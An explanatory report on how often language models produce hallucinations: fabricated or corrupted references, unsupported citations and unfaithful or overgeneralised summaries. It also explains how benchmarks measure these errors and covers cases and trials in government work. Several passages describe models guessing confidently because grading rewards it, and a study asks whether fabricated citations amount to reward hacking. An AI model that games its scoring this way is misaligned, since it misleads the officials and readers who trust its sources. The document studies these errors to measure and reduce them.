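# Factual errors by language models in official and public documents: how often they occur and documented cases

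## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and civil servants, consultants, lawyers and police officers now use them to look things up and draft documents. Much of the output is correct, but some is false, and some of these errors have reached the public: government reports have cited studies that do not exist, lawyers have filed invented judgments with courts, and chatbots have given voters wrong instructions. Researchers and journalists call such falsehoods hallucinations. Their measured rate depends heavily on what one counts as an error and what one divides the count by.

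### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for an answer of ordinary length.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a huge collection of web pages, books and articles. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this collection holds only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Later, in post-training, developers use more examples and ratings to turn the raw predictor, or base model, into an assistant that answers questions.

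A language model's training text contains millions of references, nearly all in the same format: surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The model learns this format very well. When it writes a reference, it gives a high probability to surnames common in the field and to a title built from the field's usual vocabulary. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an article with those details exists. The same steps produce correct and made-up references, so both look equally well formed. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the systems as "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* in May 2026.

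Many products now add retrieval, in which software looks up documents on the web or in a database before or while the model answers. The model then often has the correct details to copy, but it still composes the final wording by prediction, and errors remain.

### Kinds of error

Researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. In early work on automatic summaries, the word meant text that departed from its source. Later authors extended it to any factual falsehood, and some include failures to follow instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done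 so.

The narrower definition suits published documents better, because a confident falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it. The examples in the table are invented. In them, a real 2018 article by Okafor and Lind found that free school breakfasts raised attendance by 3% in one rural district.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact | "The district began serving breakfast in 1974." It began in 1991. |
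| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work, case or page that does not exist | "Okafor and Reyes (2020), *Breakfast and Reading Scores*." Nobody wrote it. |
| Corrupted reference | A citation to a real work with wrong details | The 2018 article appears with the year 2015 and without Lind's name. |
| Unsupported citation | A citation to a real source that does not say what it is cited for | "Breakfast improves exam results (Okafor and Lind, 2018)." The article measured attendance only. |
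| Unfaithful summary | A summary that adds to or contradicts the document it summarises | "The article found a 3% rise across the state." |
| Abstention | A model's refusal to answer, or its statement that it does not know | "I could not find a study of exam results." |

Hallucination is the general term and covers the four specific errors below it. An abstention is not an error, although many tests score it as one. Some errors are also harder to find than others. Searching for the title exposes most fabricated references in about a minute, but finding an unsupported citation requires reading the source.

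Some references are harder to classify as corrupted or fabricated than the table suggests. An article is still easy to find if the reference gives the wrong year, but a wrong link may lead to a different article. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work and as a fabrication if it identifies another real one, but concedes that this rule could be called arbitrary. Two careful people can therefore count different numbers of fabrications in the same reference list.

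Other kinds of falsehood can look the same as hallucinations. If a reference has the year 2015 instead of 2018, a typist may have mistyped it or a model may have corrupted it, and only knowing how the document was produced can show which happened. Outdated information was once true, as when a model whose training text ends in March names a minister who resigned in June. Kim and colleagues count errors from missing recent information as hallucinations, so some published rates include them. The distinction is still useful because a newer document corrects an outdated statement but not an invented one. A deliberate falsehood requires someone who knows a statement is untrue and wants others to believe it, so an official who publishes a fabricated reference without checking it is careless but not lying.

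### Why models guess

The best-known explanation of hallucination comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. The paper opens with a small trial in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about grading.

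The half about pretraining compares writing with sorting. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter of valid and invalid statements: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, this sorter makes mistakes, and the mistakes put a floor under the errors in the model's own text:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

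Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, with one valid date and 364 wrong ones, this ratio is tiny. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The minimum error rate is therefore high wherever valid answers are hard to tell from wrong ones.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows rules, but it can't do the same for most birthdays because a person's name gives no clue to the date. It can reproduce Einstein's birthday because the training text repeats it many times. For facts without a pattern, the share that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai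 and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

References fit this half of the account rather badly. Authors publicise their articles, so titles recur on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, and few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues admit this in the *Nature* version and suggest that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but they do not test it.

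Post-training should remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading works against this. Of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none.

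- If an error costs nothing, a guess earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 on average, which beats abstaining.
- If an error costs one point, a guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and abstaining is better.

More generally, with chance *p* of being right and a penalty of *L* points per error, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of three points above 75%, and a penalty of nine points above 90%. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of two for the 75% case, a slip: its own formula gives three.)

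Ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing. On a test of 100 questions, a model might know the answers to 60 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it will get about 68 right and 32 wrong. If it abstains on them, it will get 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore gives it a higher accuracy score, but subtracting a point for each error would lower that score to about 36 and leave the score for abstaining at 60. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by accuracy scores, so a version that guesses has an advantage.

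In an experiment reported in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions, then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved scores under every penalty they tried, including a penalty of zero. These results are good evidence that accuracy rankings make a useful safeguard look harmful, but weaker evidence that such rankings cause models to hallucinate, because the researchers did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

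### Objections and later tests

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating after training by abstaining when uncertain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give reasons to doubt that a model can do this without giving up many correct answers. A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without indicating which answers are wrong. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding when to abstain.

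AUROC is a standard measure of how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. If they are right, better grading would encourage abstention but would also lose correct answers, which developers may not accept. They propose that models hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. Their claim that the limit on AUROC may be fundamental is a conjecture.

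Training experiments so far partly support the incentive account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not to Answer in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Getting a model to adjust to a stated level of risk is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for this and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

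Naboulsi's experiments bear most directly on false references. Naboulsi asked open models of modest size 900 questions on case law, science and medicine, testing them at several stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised the rate in post-trained models but generally not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer indicated that length did not explain the effect.

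These results are what we would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most in the situations that most encouraged it, and it did not. The results could also come from a model that has only learned to follow instructions, since it too would supply references, real or not, when a user asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Under either explanation, asking a model for sources does not protect against fabrication unless somebody checks them.

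### Rates and denominators

A hallucination rate can be a share of all questions, answers attempted, references or documents, so it can't be interpreted unless the denominator is stated. If a report has 100 references and five are false, the rate is 5% by reference and 100% by document. If nine error-free reports with 100 references each are added, the rates fall to 0.5% and 10%. A reader deciding whether to trust a particular footnote needs the rate by reference, while a publisher estimating how many reports require correction needs the rate by document.

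A document with more references is also more likely to contain a false one. If each reference has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false reference is about 10% in a document with ten references and about 63% in a document with 100.

Abstentions cause a similar problem in tests of question answering. OpenAI published results for two of its models on one set of factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Those figures yield three different error rates for each model.

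| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Answers attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The middle row shows that when the newer model answered, it was still wrong more often than right, although it looks almost three times as reliable in the top row.

The same choice arises inside a single reference, which can be scored field by field or as a whole. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the publication details of 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of fields (author, title, year and so on) right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field.

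The numerator can also be wrong. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether each cited work existed. When its searches worked poorly, it failed to confirm real works, which raised the measured fabrication rate. Human checkers can make the same mistake with obscure reports and dead links. A list of scandals can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents written with AI contained no errors or errors that nobody noticed.

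### What can show that AI was used

A false reference in a published report does not prove that a language model wrote it, because people also misdate articles, copy bad references from one another and occasionally make them up. Three kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others, can tie an error to AI.

An admission by the author or publisher is the strongest evidence that someone used a language model. It usually settles that question and sometimes identifies the model, but it may not show which passages the model produced. For example, an admission that AI helped with "editing" does not establish that AI supplied the false references. An organisation in trouble may also prefer to blame software rather than its staff.

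Leftover software markers are traces, such as tags in links or citations, that a user copies from a chatbot's output into a document without noticing. A US health report contained such markers from ChatGPT. They are strong evidence that material passed through the tool, because they are hard to explain any other way. They are weaker evidence that the tool produced a particular error, since the marked link may be genuine and the false reference may have come from somewhere else. The absence of markers is little evidence that no chatbot was used, because anyone can delete them.

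The pattern of errors is the weakest sign of AI use, but often the only one available. Rao and Callison-Burch found that models either get a single field of a citation wrong or get the author, title and venue wrong together, as if they had substituted another work. They also cite an earlier analysis of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, in which every hallucinated citation had errors in several fields at once, which typing mistakes rarely cause. A reference that attributes a plausible but nonexistent article to real specialists and a real journal is therefore suspicious, and a dozen of them in one document are much more so. A single wrong year is not evidence either way, because people and models both make that mistake. Even a dozen invented articles could be the work of a dishonest human author. If the publisher denies using AI, only drafts, chat logs or similar records can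 settle the question.

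## Error rates on questions from memory and on summaries

A language model that answers a question without retrieval relies only on what it learned in pretraining, while one that summarises a report selects and rewords facts from the text it was given. Officials use models for both tasks, but researchers usually test the two separately, and the error rate on one is a poor guide to the error rate on the other.

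### Questions answered from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual memory called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The topics fall into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. The model has no search tool and gets one attempt at each question.

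Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, does the grading. As Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology, the grader compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The main result is an index, now called the net score:

net score = % correct − % incorrect

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. A correct answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, so guessing raises the expected score when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right.

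The test also produces a figure that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer states a wrong one instead of abstaining or giving part of the answer. News reports often quote it as if it were the share of all answers that are false, which can be far lower.

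Two models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they are wrong. On the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68.4% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is 70.0%, so it is wrong on 70.0% of the remaining 31.6%, or about 22% of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers only 48.3% correctly, but its hallucination rate is 4.3%, so it is wrong on about 2% of all questions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of 46.3 for Claude and 46.1 for Gemini.

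The table adds three other models, each at a high or maximum reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis published some of the figures. The rest are calculated from those, and a few are off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
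| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 9% | 70% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 49% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

The second-last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to believe an answer. On questions this hard, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers is wrong, compared with about one in 23 of Argon's.

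Which of the two models is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 scores 68 points and Argon 48. If each error subtracts nine times the value of a correct answer, Argon scores about 28 and Fable 5.1 about −131. The two tie at a penalty of almost exactly one point, the penalty used in the net score. A researcher who wants leads and will check every one loses little from a wrong suggestion and gains from Fable 5.1's wider knowledge. A press officer who will paste the answer into a public statement is better off with Argon, but will have to find about half of the answers elsewhere.

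### What the hallucination rate leaves out

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If a later version makes the same 20 errors but correctly answers ten of the questions the first version declined, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. This is partly why Fable 5.2 has a rate of about 57% while being wrong on only about 12% of all questions.

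The quirk also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has 5%. If a model with Fable 5.1's results correctly answered an additional 1% of the test's questions, all of which it used to decline, its overall index would gain 0.10 from accuracy but lose 0.11 from the resulting rise in its hallucination rate.

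A model that knows little can also have a low rate if it declines to answer nearly every question. On Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard for the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the current leaderboard, the small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, behind two versions of Gemini. The rate also depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium and 11% at high, so a rate quoted for "Carbon" without the setting is ambiguous.

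Changes between versions are easier to follow as shares of all questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers, however, rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The newer model attempted more questions, and right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change.

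Anthropic's Opus 5 had a more favourable trade-off. It scored seven points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder reported that the rate rose because the model answered more often when uncertain. Reporting only one of these figures would hide either the overall improvement or the increase in guessing.

Developers can evidently change this readiness within a year. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models held their positions mainly because of their accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). By October 2026, Google's models had the lowest rates among the leading systems, and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both stood at 50%. Abstaining more seems to have lost Argon some correct answers. It answered five percentage points fewer of the original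 questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model. This is consistent with Yona and colleagues' argument that abstaining more means losing correct answers, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

### The revision of October 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reduced the test to 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy to show differences between models. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

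A model's measured hallucination rate can depend on the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon on the old questions at the end of September. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a 4% hallucination rate for the same model on the new questions. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 7.5% to about 2% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

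Mistakes in the old answer key could produce this pattern. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A few dozen such questions would make up a large share of the recorded errors of a model that seldom guesses, but a small share for one that guesses freely. This is a conjecture, since the other changes to the questions could also have affected the two models differently. But when a model's measured error rate is only a few per cent, flaws in the test can affect that rate as much as the model's own mistakes do.

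The company keeps most of the new questions private so that developers cannot train on them. When the revision came out, average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. Outsiders can therefore use the public questions as a fair sample of the whole set. If scores on the public questions later rise above those on the private ones, memorisation will be the most likely explanation.

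Models have improved a lot over the year, even allowing for the change in questions. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a set with the easiest questions removed. That score is for Anthropic's service with its default fallback, which sends some requests to another model. In the company's tests of Fable 5.1, the fallback sent requests flagged for safety to an Opus model, which produced about 4% of the output across the whole Intelligence Index.

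Artificial Analysis chose hard, specialised questions and later removed the ones that models had mastered, so these error rates are higher than a user would see when asking about well-known facts. The test also forbids web search, which many chatbots can use. The figures therefore do not measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. They are most informative about cases where an official asks for an obscure detail, the model does not look it up, and nobody checks the reply.

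### SimpleQA Verified

A second test of memory, OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), asks shorter, more general questions about single facts such as a name or a date. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics in it, so they reduced its 4,326 questions to a cleaner set of 1,000, *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on this set when the paper appeared, 55.6, but newer models have since passed it. Kaggle hosts the leaderboard.

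That score is an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. It simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

The F-score penalizes guessing less than the net score does. Fable 5.1 and Argon tie on net score, but if they had the same numbers of right and wrong answers here as on AA-Omniscience, and partial answers counted as not attempted, Fable 5.1 would get an F-score of about 72 and Argon about 64. A model raises its F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeds half its current score, so a model scoring 72 gains by guessing when that chance is above 36%. Under the net score, the threshold is always 50%. A publisher choosing a model for careful work should therefore check the number of wrong answers as well as the ranking.

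### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has published a leaderboard since 2023 that ranks language models by how often their summaries are unfaithful to the source. Each model receives the same documents and is told to summarise them using only the passage provided. A program then compares each summary with its source and scores its factual consistency from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of summaries that count as hallucinations, so a summary with one invented figure counts the same as one with five.

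For two years the test used short documents, mostly news articles, and hallucination rates fell close to zero. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Finix S1-32B, a specialised model from AntGroup, led the leaderboard of 16 October 2025 with 0.6%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7%. Neither was among the strongest models for general reasoning. Summarising a short news story faithfully takes little knowledge or inference, and a model that stays close to the article's wording will do well.

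In November 2025 Vectara replaced the old documents with about 7,700 new ones from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology, some at least as long as a short book chapter. Error rates rose sharply because the task was harder, not because the models had become worse. Several leading reasoning models, which had been well regarded for accuracy, now exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

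Length alone can account for part of the increase, because a summary with more statements is more likely to contain at least one error. Related details are also farther apart in long documents, so a model has more chances to attach a figure to the wrong year or a condition to the wrong group. Reasoning models may have a further disadvantage because they tend to draw conclusions, and even a sensible conclusion is an addition if the source doesn't state it.

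Gemini 3 Pro also made errors far more often on questions from memory than on summaries. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it answered about 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88% on the rest, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. It made errors in 13.6% of summaries. The gap would be wider if errors were counted per statement, because an answer to a factual question is usually a single statement, while a summary contains many.

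### Errors by the software judge

Vectara's program is itself a specialised language model, and it also makes mistakes. It can flag an accurate paraphrase because the wording differs too much from the original, and it can pass a summary in which a single word, such as "not" or "some", is missing. When true error rates are low, wrongly flagged summaries can outnumber those with real errors.

For example, suppose the judge catches 90% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones (these figures are invented). A model that is unfaithful in 1% of its summaries will appear to have a rate of about 2.9%, and about two-thirds of its flagged summaries will be faithful. A model whose true rate is 5% will appear to have a rate of about 6.4%, so it will look a little over twice as unfaithful as the first model when it is really five times as unfaithful. Any judge with a similar weakness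 compresses the differences between good models, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point at the top of a leaderboard means very little.

Some disagreements come from how an unfaithful summary is defined. If an article mentions "the prime minister" and the summary adds the correct name, the summary is true, but a strict definition counts it as unfaithful because the name isn't in the article. The strict definition is usually right for an official summarising evidence, because readers will assume that everything in the summary comes from the document, and the next name the model adds may be wrong.

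A consistency score also ignores omissions, so a model could achieve a nearly perfect rate by copying the first three sentences of every document, however useless the result. Other tests on long documents check whether the answer includes required points. In GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI that Artificial Analysis also runs, models complete 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and a software judge checks the answers against 1,275 criteria. The judge is given the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document, so it can confirm that a required point is present but will miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions.

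Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work from the same company, combines the two approaches. Three judges grade whether each piece of work contains what the task required, and the current version also checks the work against the source documents. A material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. This scoring is closer to what a publisher needs, since one invented fact can force the withdrawal of an otherwise good report.

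### Summaries that claim too much

A summary that invents no facts can still mislead by stating a study's conclusions more broadly than the study does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested for this error in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. The summaries came from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

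They looked for three changes of wording. The invented school breakfast study from the table of definitions can illustrate them. In that study, free breakfasts raised attendance by 3% in one rural district.

- A summary drops the limits on who was studied: "Free breakfasts raised attendance among schoolchildren."
- It turns a past result into a standing truth: "Free breakfasts raise attendance."
- It turns a finding into advice: "Schools should offer free breakfasts to raise attendance."

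Each step is small, and a program that looks for contradictions may accept all three sentences. A minister who reads only the last one would not learn that the evidence came from a single district.

Most of the models wrote summaries that generalised more broadly than the original texts. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share of summaries that did so ranged from 26% to 73%. Claude models did considerably better. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Overgeneralised conclusions were about twice as likely when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token.

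They also compared the models' summaries with ones that people had written, and report an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralising. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this ratio does not mean "almost five times as likely". If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4.85 gives a probability of about 35% for the models' summaries, which is three and a half times as high and still a large difference.

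These percentages may not hold for current models, since the ones tested date from early 2025 or before and all the leading developers have replaced them several times. The study also counted uses of the present tense, a normal convention in writing for the public, so some of what it counted may have misled nobody. But the problem does not depend on a particular model. Summaries are supposed to be short, qualifications make them longer, and a leaderboard of factual consistency gives developers little reason to preserve those qualifications.

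### Trials in two governments

Government trials are closer to real office work than these tests, although they are much smaller. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, tested Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model had to summarise the submissions, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations, and calls for more regulation, and give page references. ASIC gave ten staff members the same task. Five reviewers then scored the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They weren't told that the trial involved AI, although three later said they had suspected it.

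The human summaries earned 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. People did better on every criterion, especially at finding references to ASIC in long documents. Reviewers complained that the model's summaries missed emphasis and context, contained some incorrect information and focused on side issues. They thought such summaries might create more work, because somebody would have to check them against the submissions.

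These percentages measure quality rather than error rates, and a summary could lose points for poor focus without containing a false statement. The trial is also dated, and it used only a handful of documents and a model that was already behind the best of its time. Its design is still useful, because a department would learn more about a current model from blind reviewers, a human comparison group and a task taken from its own work than from a public leaderboard. Few agencies have published anything similar.

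From October to December 2024, the United Kingdom's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. It published its evaluation in 2025. Most of the participants were volunteers, and about 300 people agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data. When evaluators observed staff carrying out set tasks, those with Copilot summarised reports faster and more accurately than those without it, but they were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel.

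The evaluation also asked users whether they had identified hallucinations. Of those who responded, 22% said they had and 43% said they had not. This is a share of users over three months, so it cannot be compared with Vectara's figure, which is a share of summaries. If each user had asked for 100 pieces of work and noticed every error, an error rate of only 0.25% per piece would have led 22% of users to find at least one. If the true rate was 1%, about 63% of users would have received an error, and roughly two-thirds of them would have failed to notice or report it. The survey results are consistent with either rate, because a user who never compared a summary with its source would truthfully answer that they had seen no hallucinations.

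## Invented references and unsupported citations in research answers

A model answering a research question can make mistakes both in naming relevant works and in stating what they found. The newest models seldom make up references, but unsupported citations are harder to get rid of, even when a model can search the web.

### The same prompts, three years apart

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics in various disciplines, then tried to find all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fabrications joined a real author's name to an invented title, as Naser notes in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

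Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to current models as part of an attempt to reproduce 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did. Turner's (2026) blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

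Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that a trend line fitted to the models' results by release date has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect here is the share of fabricated references, originally 55%, the trend line could still be as high as 11%, and individual models can be well above it.

When Queen and Zou introduce the result, they do not say whether the models could search the web. This affects how to interpret the improvement, because a low rate would show that a model remembers the literature better or has learned when not to cite only if it had no access to search.

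The prompts also let the model choose which works to cite. A short review of a broad topic can rely on famous articles, but an answer to a narrow question often can't. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche domains among the effects that have weakened but not disappeared, so the same models may do worse on an obscure subject.

### Why other audits found far more

Two other studies from 2026 found much higher rates. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then checked 69,557 references against three databases of scholarly works. The share that failed the check ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. *GHOSTCITE*, by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, tested 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. The models produced 375,440 references, and the share that failed its check ranged from 14% to 95% depending on the model.

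The table gives Naser's results.

| Model | Developer | References supplied | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 8,471 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 7,976 | 48.3% |
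| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6,834 | 56.8% |

All ten models received the same prompts and checks, so most of this fivefold range must come from differences between the models. Several are small versions that developers sell for speed and low cost, and the list includes neither of the models that Queen and Zou single out. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, with GPT-5-mini beating GPT-5-nano and Maverick beating Scout. Newer versions improved less consistently. OpenAI's mini model improved greatly from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's Haiku got worse.

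The two GPT-5 models also gave at most about half as many references as the others. Naser's figures don't show whether these models left out uncertain references, as Kalai and colleagues argue models should do more often, or just tend to give shorter lists.

Published error rates usually describe models that developers have already replaced. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among the 2026 publications whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Gabashvili also cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of 5,343 medical publications, in which the newest model tested had a median age of 14.2 months at publication. Slow peer review is only part of the cause, since 80.6% of the journal articles whose newest tested model had been superseded by publication were already out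 of date when the journal received them.

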